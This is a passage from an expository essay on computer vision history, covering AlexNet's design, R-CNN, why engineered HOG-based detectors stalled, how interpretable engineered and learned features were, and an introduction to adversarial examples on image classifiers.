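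The 2012 table also suggests what still helped an engineered system. Tokyo submitted four ways of combining its feature types, some with fitted weights and some by plain addition, and their errors all fell between 26.2% and 27.0%. XRCE, working with the French institute INRIA, gained much more from larger vectors. Its error was 33.4% with Fisher vectors of 64,000 numbers per photograph and 27.1% with vectors of about a million, though the team also changed how it merged SIFT with colour, which may explain part of the gain. Oxford's basic system reached 27.3% with 270,000 numbers. If results can be compared across teams, most of the gain from size had come by that point.

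### Inside AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The program's only preprocessing is to scale and crop each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and subtract each pixel's average value over the training set. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels then enters the first of eight learned layers. This layer's 96 filters move across the crop in steps of four pixels, and each produces a 55 by 55 grid of numbers. Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit receives every output of the layer below. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, one per category.

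A function called the softmax turns the 1,000 final scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so with three categories, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. In this example, the loss would be 0.41 if the correct label received the 67%, and 2.41 if it received the 9%.

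The five convolutional layers contain only about 2.3 million of the network's 60 million parameters, but removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two percentage points.

Researchers had used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s, but training one as large as 2012's AlexNet had been impractical. One obstacle was the function that each unit applied to its weighted sum, typically tanh, a curve that levels off at 1 and −1. At an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01, and backpropagation multiplies such slopes together as it moves down through the layers, so the lower layers receive very small gradients. AlexNet instead used rectified units, which output max(0, x) and have a slope of 1 for any positive input. In the team's test on a smaller network, rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than tanh units.

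The other obstacle was computing power. The team trained the network on two GTX 580 graphics cards, consumer hardware for video games, with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network didn't fit on one card, so the team put half of the filters on each and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, or roughly 840,000 steps of gradient descent at 128 photographs per step.

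A network of this size can memorise its training examples. Picking one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the whole training set supplied around 12 million bits of labels to determine 60 million parameters. The team had two main defences:

- **Data augmentation** creates altered copies of the training photographs. A 224-pixel crop can sit in 32 × 32 positions inside a 256-pixel image, and each crop can also be mirrored, so every photograph yields 2,048 variants. The program also shifted the colours at random, as a change of lighting would.
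- **Dropout** sets each unit's output to zero with probability one half at every training step, in the first two fully connected layers. A unit then can't rely on any particular other unit being present. The price was about twice as many training steps.

The designers still made many choices by hand, including the number of layers, the filter sizes, the pooling windows and which layers communicated between the cards. They wrote a formula that scales down a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same position, and set its four constants by checking results on validation photographs, much as Lowe had set SIFT's. This formula reduced top-5 error by 1.2 points. They also adjusted the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) manually during training, dividing it by ten whenever progress stalled.

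The Toronto team also used augmentation to supply human knowledge about photographs. Lowe had written a normalisation step to reduce the effect of lighting. The team conveyed the same knowledge through altered training examples, which lowered top-1 error by more than a percentage point. Nobody specified what any filter should respond to, but after training, the first layer contained edge filters at various angles and widths, along with coloured blobs. Without anyone planning it, the filters on one graphics card mostly ignored colour in every run, while those on the other specialised in it.

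### Where Oxford held its own

SuperVision also won the localisation task, with an error of 33.5%, or 34.2% using only the supplied data. Oxford came second with 50.0%. Since the task includes naming the object, some of this gap comes from SuperVision's better labels, but not all of it. Dividing each team's localisation success rate by its classification success rate suggests that SuperVision placed a correct box in about 79% of the photographs it labelled correctly, and Oxford in about 68%.

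Oxford's result may understate what engineered systems could do on this task. The University of Amsterdam won localisation in 2011 with an error of 42.5% but did not enter it in 2012. The categories had changed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the network's lead over Amsterdam's 2011 result would have been about 8 points, rather than the 16 it had over Oxford.

SuperVision's lead was also uneven across categories. In ImageNet's later analysis of the contest, it localised objects better than Oxford in 825 of the 1,000 categories. Its biggest wins included Irish terriers, by 67 points, and weasels, by 60. Oxford won by 69 points on bearskin hats, 45 on rugby balls and 36 on microwave ovens.

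To see what set these categories apart, the organisers measured how easy it was to guess an object's box without looking at the photograph. They took the box around one object and used it, unchanged, as the guess for the category's other photographs. This often succeeds when the object usually fills the frame, and hardly ever when it is small and could be anywhere. The average success rate was 20.8% over all ImageNet categories but only 5.7% over those that Oxford won. On the 239 hardest categories, SuperVision no longer had a consistent lead. A plausible reason is that Oxford's detector tried its template at many positions and sizes, whereas SuperVision predicted the box's coordinates directly with a regression model. Russakovsky and colleagues consider SuperVision's detection model the weaker of the two.

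Engineered systems had no comparable area of strength in plain classification. The Tokyo system's largest wins over SuperVision were by 6 points, on categories such as fountains and jigsaw puzzles, while SuperVision won by 52 points on weasels.

### R-CNN on PASCAL VOC

On the same blind-guess measure, the twenty PASCAL classes averaged 8.8%, much closer to the figure for the categories where Oxford had done well. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that the ImageNet result would carry over to PASCAL's detection task, where deformable part models were strong. According to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), researchers argued vigorously about this at the ImageNet contest's 2012 workshop.

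Girshick had helped develop the deformable part model. The new group's detector, R-CNN (regions with CNN features, where CNN stands for convolutional neural network), works in stages:

1. An existing method called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object of any kind.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and passes it through a copy of AlexNet without the final layer, which gives 4,096 numbers.
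3. A linear SVM for each class scores those numbers.
4. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, and a separately fitted regression corrects the edges of the boxes.

On PASCAL VOC 2010, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for the deformable part model and 40.4% for the best earlier system, which combined deformable part models with image segmentation. The most informative comparison is with a detector from Amsterdam that used the same region proposals but described each region with SIFT and bags of visual words. It scored 35.1% and needed about 360,000 numbers to describe each region.

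The gains varied widely by class. Average precision for dogs rose from 17.8% with the deformable part model to 70.0% with R-CNN, and for cats from 27.0% to 69.9%. For buses it rose only from 53.4% to 59.7%, and for bottles from 35.5% to 35.9%.

R-CNN had more training data than the deformable part model, which didn't use ImageNet. PASCAL had too few labelled objects to train a large network, so the group first trained the network on ImageNet's 1.2 million classification photographs and then continued training it on PASCAL, a step called fine-tuning that added about 8 points. The 20-point difference therefore reflects both learned features and many more labels, and doesn't show that a network would have won with PASCAL's data alone. In practice, though, a large part of the network's appeal was that it could reuse what it had learned on another task.

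R-CNN was also still a pipeline. It mainly replaced the features, and it still used region proposals that people had designed. To train the SVMs, the group had to choose the overlap with a true object below which a region counted as background. It tried several values and settled on 0.3. Using 0.5 would have lowered the score by 5 points.

### How the field responded

Around the time of the 2012 contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton says the paper's system beat the state of the art at semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to). He says one reviewer objected that the paper "tells us nothing about computer vision because everything's learned".

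Hinton doesn't name the paper, but the description fits *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012). It came from LeCun's group and appeared at a machine learning conference instead. If that was the paper, "everything" was an exaggeration, because the method began by computing a tree of image segments from differences between pixels.

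Hinton tells the story as an example of closed minds. But in his account, the reviewer didn't dispute the system's accuracy and complained instead that a learned system gives other researchers no principles to build on. Better benchmark scores don't answer that complaint. Still, it allowed someone to reject a more accurate method for reasons that had nothing to do with whether it worked.

Convolutional networks had already done well in a narrower contest. In January 2011, they took the top places in a contest on recognising traffic signs, with about 99% of signs correct, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (2011). The leading entry was called "cnn_hog3", which suggests that it also used HOG features. Traffic signs are a narrow and standardised class of object, so a sceptic could reasonably have objected that terriers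 and teapots would be harder, until networks also succeeded on ImageNet.

Hinton recalls that the leaders of the field looked at the 2012 result and "within a year they all switched". For classification this is nearly right. The vast majority of the 24 teams in the 2013 contest used convolutional networks, as Russakovsky and colleagues report, and so did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. The lowest top-5 errors with only the supplied training data were:

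| Year | Best entry without a convolutional network | Best entry with one |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none |
| 2011 | 25.8% | none |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | none among the leaders | 6.7% |

Oxford's group illustrates the change. In 2013 it entered a deeper version of its Fisher vectors, which had an error of 23.1%, and a convolutional network, which had an error of 17.7%. Combining them reduced the error to 15.2%. In 2014 two of its members, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, entered networks with up to 19 layers of weights, came second in classification and won localisation. Tokyo's group was slower to change and entered Fisher vectors again in 2013, with an error of 24.4%.

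Detection took longer to change. An Amsterdam system built on colour SIFT won ImageNet's first detection contest, in 2013. Its network only estimated which objects a photograph was likely to contain, which raised mAP from 19.2% to 22.6%, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013). The best detector based purely on a network and trained without outside data scored 11.5%, only a point above a deformable part model. After the contest, R-CNN scored 31.4% on the same test photographs, using ImageNet's classification data as well. The winning detector in 2014, also a convolutional network, reached 43.9%.

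Some researchers found the change painful. Pascal Fua, who leads a vision laboratory in Switzerland, told CVPR Daily (2020) that 2012 felt like "a major tsunami" and that a couple of difficult years followed. As a doctoral student, he had heard that neural networks did not work and should be left alone, so he knew very little about them when they came back.

Engineered classifiers were still improving somewhat when most teams left them. The 22.4% in the 2013 column came from the National University of Singapore, which had extended its winning method from PASCAL VOC 2012. It was almost 4 points better than Tokyo's result of the year before. The Singapore team used this system mainly as part of a larger entry, where it was combined with convolutional networks and helped bring the error down to 13.0%.

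## Why had the engineered systems stopped improving?

Engineered classifiers were still gaining a little on ImageNet in 2013, but engineered detectors had almost stalled on PASCAL VOC. In the paper that introduced R-CNN, Girshick and colleagues describe progress between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems and from minor variants of methods that already worked. According to *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), researchers disagreed about whether to blame the features, the training set or the learning algorithm.

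Some of these causes would have been easier to remove than others. If detectors only lacked photographs or computing power, they would have started improving again as both became cheaper. But more of either would not have helped much if the features discarded information that a classifier needed.

### What HOG leaves out

Because HOG keeps only gradient totals for each cell, windows that look different to a person can have nearly the same description. If two windows have identical descriptions, a classifier must give both the same score, however much data it has trained on. How often this matters for real objects is an empirical question.

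Vondrick and colleagues studied it by turning HOG descriptions back into pictures. They paired millions of image patches with their HOG descriptions and fitted two matched dictionaries, one of small pictures and one of HOG patterns. To convert a new description, their program finds a weighted sum of HOG patterns that reproduces it, then applies the same weights to the matching pictures. If a description is 0.7 times one pattern plus 0.3 times another, the result is 0.7 times the first pattern's picture plus 0.3 times the second's.

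The group applied this to the most confident mistakes of the deformable part model (DPM). The DPM had reported a car in a patch of sea water, and the picture rebuilt from HOG did look like a car. It had also reported buses as chairs and cherries as people. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that a better learning algorithm or a larger dataset would probably not remove such errors. The examples alone are fairly weak evidence, though. A window gets a high score because its gradients match the template, so a picture made from those gradients is likely to resemble the object.

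The group's other test was more demanding because people did the classifier's job. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at pictures rebuilt from HOG and decided whether each one showed a given object. For each class, the researchers took about 5,000 windows from the DPM's top detections on VOC 2007, about 20% of which contained the object. They showed each window to 25 people and averaged the answers into a score to rank the windows as a detector does.

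Participants tied with the DPM on cars, did slightly better on chairs, and did slightly worse at finding people, which the researchers attribute to a human tendency to see figures in abstract drawings. Cats seemed to leave the most room for improvement. When the researchers repeated the chair test with the original pixels, participants' accuracy was nearly perfect. Vondrick and colleagues infer that the DPM was probably close to the best performance HOG allows, and that HOG may be "too lossy" for high performance.

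The chair result is the most convincing part, since the same kind of participant succeeded with pixels and struggled with HOG. But some of the loss came from the pictures, which left out detail that HOG contains. A much slower method, which draws triangles one at a time and keeps those that improve the match, recovered finer detail after running for days. The test also used only windows from the DPM's top detections, so it doesn't cover objects that the DPM missed.

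A tie with people is strong evidence of a ceiling only if people are very good at the task. Parikh and Zitnick (2010), in *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, had found reason to doubt that they are. They displayed feature lists as grids of coloured blocks, so that participants could not use what they knew about dogs or kitchens. After seeing labelled examples, participants sorted new grids into categories. Ten standard classifiers received the same numbers, and the best one consistently beat the participants, who did about as well as a simple rule that copies the label of the most similar example. Vondrick's pictures at least looked like objects, so participants could draw on their experience of seeing real ones, but a better classifier might still have extracted more from HOG than they did.

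Parikh and Zitnick also varied the features, the classifier and the amount of training data. On every dataset where the classifiers worked reasonably well, the choice of features affected accuracy more than the other two did. On the PASCAL photographs, part of that effect came from features that people had labelled by hand, such as whether an object was furry or had a head. Parikh and Zitnick warn that a person may recognise a cat first and only then mark it as furry.

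### More photographs for the same templates

Carl Vondrick also worked on *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu et al., 2015), which attributed more of the problem to the models. The team collected 81,075 labelled objects in eleven PASCAL classes, compared with 6,167 in the 2010 contest's data for those classes, and trained HOG templates with linear SVMs on larger and larger portions of them.

At first, adding data sometimes made the detectors worse. One cause was the constant C, which sets how much the SVM's training losses count relative to its penalty on large weights. The SVM sums the losses over all examples, so twice as many cars contribute twice as much. A value of C that suits a small training set therefore lets the template overfit a large one. Many standard detectors used one fixed value for every class.

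Another cause was that a lower training loss did not always mean fewer errors. A template trained only on frontal faces made 470 errors on the full set of training images, while one trained on faces from all angles made 900. Yet the all-angles template had the lower SVM loss, 1.29 against 3.48. A few hard examples can have very large losses, and training distorts the template to reduce them.

The group corrected for both problems, sorted the examples into groups of similar views and trained a separate template for each group. Performance levelled off at about ten templates with about 100 positive examples each. On a logarithmic scale it still crept upwards, so each tenfold increase in data bought roughly the same small gain. Motorbikes had the steepest curve, and extending it to an average precision of 95% would take 10¹² examples, or more than a hundred pictures of motorbikes for every person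 alive. (Zhu and colleagues note that 95% might be out of reach at any price.)

Deformable part models (DPMs) had much the same problem. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015) assembled a training set of 25,774 cars from five collections. A DPM with four components trained on the full set did only 1% better than one trained on a third of it. Adding components helped, up to 16 for cars and 10 for horses, but a detector with 30 did worse than one with four.

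One HOG-based method did keep improving with more data. It trains a separate SVM for every object in the training set, so its capacity grows with the set. But trained on all the data, it reached only 52.7% on cars, against 69.1% for the best DPM. Modolo and colleagues also report that running ten thousand of these SVMs took about ten minutes per photograph.

Zhu and colleagues argue that HOG features still held unused information at these plateaus, and their best evidence comes from faces. Their mixtures of rigid templates reached 76% with 900 training faces. A part model using the same HOG features, but trained with hand-marked facial landmarks, reached 91% with fewer than 200 faces. By extrapolation, the rigid templates would have needed about 10¹⁰ faces to match the part model.

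To find out where the gain came from, the group built an intermediate model. It allowed only arrangements of parts that occurred in the training photographs, but its templates shared the same parts, so an eye seen in one pose also helped train the templates for other poses. This model reached 85%. Allowing arrangements that were not in the training photographs added the remaining six points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A detector that scores 91% using HOG proves that HOG holds at least enough information for 91% on that test. Vondrick's participants give a rough idea of the upper limit for a few other classes, but they were compared with the DPM, which already has movable parts. Zhu and colleagues mostly showed that rigid templates were well below HOG's limit. Their largest gain also depended on people marking landmarks. When the program had to find the parts itself,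 the DPM scored 79% on faces, only three points above the rigid templates. On buses it scored 63% against the templates' 56%, and the group's more flexible variants did about as well. Zhu and colleagues also concede that HOG is "certainly limited".

Some of the DPM's shortfall came from a much simpler design decision, how to group the training objects. Its designers sorted them by the width-to-height ratio of their bounding boxes and trained a component for each group, but a cat can lie, sit or face the camera in boxes of similar shape. Divvala and colleagues instead grouped objects by the similarity of their HOG descriptions. With 15 groups per class, mean average precision on VOC 2007 rose from 32.3% to 34.6%. Making more groups by shape lowered it by 1.2 points. The researchers tried more than 15 appearance-based groups on four classes, but the gains had levelled off.

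They then switched off the movable parts and used one rigid, high-resolution template per group. The original DPM fell to 27.3% without its parts, but the version with better groups still scored 30.9%, close to the complete original. Most of the field, including the researchers themselves, had considered the movable parts the DPM's most important idea, but much of the parts' benefit apparently came from compensating for bad grouping.

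### Learned features inside a deformable part model

The DPM's parts also compensated for HOG's weaknesses. Showing this required changing the features while keeping the rest of the detector mostly unchanged. That became easier after Girshick and colleagues rewrote the DPM as a convolutional network.

Sliding a root or part filter over an image is what a convolutional layer does. The springs become a form of pooling. Ordinary max pooling in effect gives no penalty for a shift inside its window and rules out any shift beyond it, while a spring's penalty grows with distance at a rate set by training. Another convolutional layer then adds up the scores of the root and the parts at their anchors, using a filter with one weight of 1 for each and zeros elsewhere. The network then takes the highest score among the components. The designers' decision about how to combine the parts is now a set of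 ones and zeros, which training could in principle adjust.

The group then replaced HOG with the output of the fifth convolutional layer of a network like AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet. It kept that network fixed and trained DPMs on top. The results on VOC 2007 were:

| Features | Parts per component | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | none | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Learned | none | 43.3% |
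| Learned | 4 | 44.2% |
| Learned | 8 | 44.4% |

Adding eight parts raised the score by 8.5 points with HOG but only 1.1 with the learned features. For cats, the score rose from 8.5% to 23.0% with HOG and from 37.2% to 38.0% with the learned features. This is probably because the fifth layer already contains something like part detectors. Each of its outputs depends on a patch of 163 by 163 pixels, and one of its 256 channels responds strongly to faces. HOG only records edges in small cells, so a DPM built on it has to assemble a face or a wheel from those edges.

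Girshick and colleagues tested this idea by removing the explicit parts and letting each learned feature shift by one cell without penalty. This version scored 45.2%, better than any version with parts, and ran faster. Yet removing the DPM's parts from the best detector of 2012 would have suggested that they were essential. A hand-made structure that helps a weak system can therefore be nearly useless in a stronger one.

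The gap between HOG and learned features is harder to interpret. As with R-CNN, the network had learned from ImageNet's labels, which the HOG detector never used, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better features from that of more data. The group also trained the DPM differently when it used learned features, including badly placed boxes around real objects among the negative examples. Without these, its best version scored 38.8% instead of 45.2%, and its lead over HOG, which scored 33.7%, shrank from 11.5 points to 5.1. Wan and colleagues trained both kinds of detector with the same standard procedure and still found a gap of about ten points. They also found that parts helped HOG far more than they helped learned features.

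Learning did not guarantee better features. In the R-CNN paper, Girshick and colleagues compare two earlier attempts to use learned features in a DPM. One replaced HOG with a learned dictionary of 100 patterns, each 7 by 7 pixels, and scored 34.3%. The other added to HOG the output of a classifier trained to recognise 150 kinds of contour, and scored 29.1%. They beat their developers' own HOG baselines by 4 and 2.5 points respectively, but the first barely beat the best public DPM and the second did not. Both kinds of learned feature had a single layer and covered small patches. The contour classifier's training also did not depend on whether the detector later found the object.

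### Credit assignment

When a system with several stages makes a mistake, something has to determine which stage should change and how. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and an ordinary pipeline has no automatic way to solve it.

Suppose, for example, that the first stage takes two measurements of an animal's coat and passes on their average. The measurements are 0.8 and 0.2 for a Samoyed and 0.2 and 0.8 for a white wolf, so the classifier receives 0.5 for both. It multiplies this by a weight to produce an output, which should be 1 for the Samoyed and 0 for the wolf. The best possible weight is 1, which gives 0.5 for both animals, 0.5 too low for the Samoyed and 0.5 too high for the wolf. The gradient for the weight is then (−0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0, so training stops, and more photographs of similar animals would not restart it.

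Backpropagation would carry the error back to the first stage, where each measurement has a weight of 0.5. The gradient is (−0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = −0.3 for the first measurement's weight and (−0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = +0.3 for the second's. One gradient descent step of size 0.5 therefore raises the first weight to 0.65 and lowers the second to 0.35, which changes the outputs to 0.59 for the Samoyed and 0.41 for the wolf. The final error contained the information needed to correct the first stage, but a pipeline does not send it there.

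In an engineered system, researchers had to find the weak stage themselves. Parikh and Zitnick (2011) did this systematically in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* by having people take over one stage of a part-based detector at a time. When people labelled small, isolated patches as head, torso, leg and so on, average precision on a sample of PASCAL photographs rose by as much as 24 points. Having people do non-maximum suppression, with the whole image available as context, raised it by up to 15 points. Replacing the program's rule for how parts should be arranged with human judgment made no consistent difference.

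This guidance was useful but much coarser than a gradient. It pointed to part detection, but not to which of HOG's numbers should change or in what direction. Parikh and Zitnick also acknowledge that their method ignores how the stages depend on one another. For example, the arrangement of parts could matter more when the part detectors are weak. Girshick's results fit that caution, because the value of the parts changed a great deal with learned features.

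Separate training can also cause errors even when every stage works as intended. Wan and colleagues give the example of a person detector with one template for whole bodies and another for partly hidden people. Both templates respond to a photograph of a fully visible person. The second template's smaller box is wrong here, but similar boxes are correct in other photographs, so standard training never uses it as a negative example. If the smaller box scores higher, non-maximum suppression keeps it and deletes the correct box.

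To fix this, Wan and colleagues measured the loss on the boxes left after non-maximum suppression. When suppression keeps the wrong box, their loss lowers its score and raises the score of the best box near the true position until that box ranks higher. Only a loss computed over the whole image can do this, because neither template is wrong on its own.

### Data and computing power before 2012

PASCAL VOC was too small to train a large network, so Girshick and colleagues first trained R-CNN's network on ImageNet. Before a dataset that large existed, researchers had little to train deep features on, which helps explain why nobody had replaced the engineered features sooner.

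AlexNet and the engineered systems had the same labelled photographs in the 2012 ImageNet contest, so a difference in data doesn't explain why the engineered systems did so much worse. AlexNet learned better features from the photographs, while the engineered systems could use the labels only to fit the stages after the features.

An experiment with R-CNN on ImageNet's detection task isolates this difference. With the network's features fixed and SVMs trained on a small set of photographs, R-CNN scored 20.9%. Adding up to 500 labelled objects per class to the SVMs' training data raised the score to 24.1%, but raising the limit to 1,000 added nothing. The SVMs had stopped benefiting from more data, much as the HOG templates had, even though these features were learned. Using the larger set to adjust the network as well raised the score to 29.7%. The plateau therefore seems to come from freezing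 the features, whether they were learned or designed by hand.

Engineered detectors also gained less from extra computation than neural networks did. Replacing R-CNN's network with Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer one raised its score on VOC 2007 from 58.5% to 66.0%, using about seven times as much computation. At the other extreme, the method with one SVM per training object took ten minutes per photograph and was less accurate than the DPM. Enlarging Fisher vectors had been a better use of computation on ImageNet, until those gains also shrank.

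### How much each explanation carries

For detection, the experiments by Wan and colleagues come closest to putting numbers on the explanations, because they changed one thing at a time. Their mean average precision on VOC 2007 was:

| Detector | Standard training | Loss measured after non-maximum suppression | Features also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, no parts | 22.8% | 23.9% | not applicable |
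| HOG with parts | 30.7% | 33.2% | not applicable |
| Learned features, no parts | 38.7% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| Learned features with parts | 40.8% | 43.3% | 46.5% |

The best learned detector scores 15.8 points higher than the HOG detector with parts. Changing the features accounts for 10.1 of those points, measuring the loss after non-maximum suppression for 2.5, and adjusting all the stages together for 3.2. Weak features were therefore the largest immediate cause of the stall, although the 10.1 points include the benefit of ImageNet's labels. The models built on HOG were a smaller cause. Better grouping gained Divvala and colleagues 2.3 points, and only the hand-marked faces suggest that much more improvement was possible.

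Joint fitting was probably more important than its 5.7-point gain suggests. The learned features had themselves come from end-to-end training on ImageNet, which adjusted every layer to reduce the final error. HOG had no comparable way to improve. Data and computing power mainly explain the timing, because they made it practical to train the features as well. Without that training, more data or computing power would have helped the engineered detectors only slowly.

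## Were the engineered systems easier to understand or safer?

The reviewer who rejected a paper from LeCun's group because "everything's learned" thought the field was giving up understanding for accuracy. The case for constructed AI rests on a similar belief, that people can understand what they build and therefore make it safe. Engineered vision systems are a good test of this belief because researchers studied their failures closely.

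Understanding a vision system can mean knowing how each stage computes its output, being able to predict what the whole system will do, or being able to guarantee that it has some property. Anyone with the recipe for HOG can work out by hand how a pixel with gradient (3, 4) splits its vote between two bins. AlexNet's arithmetic is just as open to inspection, but there is no recorded reason for any of its 60 million weights. Knowing a system's recipe doesn't automatically allow an engineer to predict whether a detector will find a cyclist at dusk, or to guarantee that a brighter exposure never changes the output.

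### Could designers read their own features?

Researchers usually looked at HOG through a black-and-white diagram that shows how strong the edges are in each direction in each cell. Vondrick and colleagues tested how much people could see in these diagrams by showing them diagrams of 2,000 windows containing objects from PASCAL VOC 2011 and asking which of the twenty classes each one showed. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Crowd workers, who first had to pass a training course and an exam, named 19.1% correctly. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT named 23.3% correctly. The students did best on television monitors (67%) and bicycles (44%) and recognised none of the sheep or sofas.

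The standard diagram was partly at fault, because it hid information in the HOG features even from specialists. When crowd workers saw pictures that the group's program had rebuilt from the same features, they named 38.3% correctly. They were still wrong more often than right, but the researchers report no score for the original crops on this task, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from HOG and how much from seeing an object without its surroundings.

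The rebuilt pictures did help predict which classes HOG detectors would do well on. The detectors tended to score well on classes that people could easily name from the pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Individual failures were harder to foresee. The deformable part model mistook a patch of sea water for a car, which made sense only after the researchers had turned the features back into a picture. Another of their photographs shows a man in a dark room. Because HOG scales up weak gradients, the rebuilt picture also shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair that a person can't see in the photograph. Dalal and Triggs had included that scaling on purpose, to cope with uneven lighting, but someone could know about it and still not expect the lamp post.

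Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) complained that vision systems of the time failed "abruptly and seemingly inexplicably". They proposed describing in words when a system tends to fail, such as when a photograph is blurry or a face is turned to one side. Successes could be just as hard to explain. Divvala and colleagues found that the field had overrated the movable parts of the deformable part model, which had already received a lifetime achievement award from the PASCAL challenge.

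### How readable are learned features?

Nobody wrote the learned features by hand, so there is no written definition to read, but some of the tools used to study engineered features also work on learned ones. Vondrick and colleagues used their program to rebuild pictures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the results were blurry but kept rough shapes and colours. Girshick's group looked for the images that most strongly activate a chosen unit, which is a simple way to find units that respond to, for example, faces.

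Researchers can sometimes also trace how units combine. The weights of one trained network contain the connection "Window + Car body + Wheels → Car", which is about as clear as a rule an engineer might have written. In the next layer, however, the network spreads its car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs.

Findings like these explain single units or small groups in networks with thousands of them. Even those explanations are incomplete, because a set of photographs that activate a unit doesn't show what else would activate it. HOG's designers therefore knew much more about how their features worked, but this gave them only a modest advantage in predicting what a detector would do with a new photograph.

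### Tracing an error to its cause

Engineers can repair a system more easily if they can find out why it went wrong. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorted the most confident false alarms of two engineered detectors by type. Of the deformable part model's false alarms for cars, 53% were duplicates or badly placed boxes around real cars. For cows, 71% were confusions with similar classes, mostly other animals. Only 20% of the false alarms for cars were on plain background or unlabelled objects, so mistaking a patch of sea water for a car was not the typical error.

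The group could link some weaknesses to design choices, which gave them real understanding of the detectors and suggested what to change. HOG is designed to ignore small shifts, which may make it too coarse to tell a cow from a horse. The other detector, which used bags of visual words, handled unusual viewpoints and hidden parts better, but its performance depended more on the object's size. Adding components to the deformable part model had made it less sensitive to viewpoint.

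But the sorting itself needs only a detector's boxes and scores, so it works equally well on a neural network. Girshick and colleagues ran the same analysis on R-CNN, found that badly placed boxes were its main problem, and added a regression step that corrects the boxes' edges.

Pipelines did make it easier for researchers to test a stage by replacing it, as Parikh and Zitnick did when they had people take over parts of a person detector. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues studied a system that labels every region of a photograph by combining evidence from small segments, object detectors and the type of scene. When people labelled the segments in isolation, their accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 77.4% for the program. Yet putting the people's labels into the system improved its final accuracy by 5%,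 because people made different mistakes and the rest of the system could correct more of them. By studying those mistakes, the researchers found a simple change to the program's own labels that improved the final result by 2.4%.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found something similar in a system that writes captions for photographs. One stage lists words for what it detects, another turns them into candidate sentences, and the last picks the best sentence. All three stages were trained, each separately, but they pass plain English to one another, which is about as readable as a connection between stages can be.

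For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word detector wrongly listed "computer". When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language stage treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person. Across 1,000 photographs, human corrections to the word detector improved the results by 18%, corrections to the language stage by 3%, and corrections to the last stage by 27%. The last stage mattered most, although the system's designers had expected the word detector to.

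In both experiments, the researchers could inspect what passed between the stages and measure how well each stage worked, but they still had to run the complete system to find out whether improving a stage would help.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong. In *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023), an 18-layer network correctly classifies a photograph as a golden retriever, then classifies it as a cabbage butterfly after a small change to the pixels. The attacker could choose which wrong label the network gave, and the demonstration program had originally used "great white shark".

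To make such an image, an attacker who knows the network's weights can use backpropagation. The attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves the pixels to raise the loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

With ε = 4, every number in the image goes up or down by 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. Projected gradient descent, a stronger version, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change to any number within ε.

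Such small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. Suppose a linear classifier works directly on the 196,608 numbers in a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, and every weight is either 0.00001 or −0.00001. If each number moves by 4 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 196,608 × 4 × 0.00001, or about 7.9. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.02. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

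This calculation doesn't require a deep network. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines and small neural networks on handwritten characters in 2013, and research on fooling conventional classifiers goes back to at least 2004. The problem became famous when Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated it on deep networks. In a typical example from *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a network classifies with high confidence a slightly altered photograph of a redbone dog as a hand blower.

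### Did attacks also fool SIFT and HOG?

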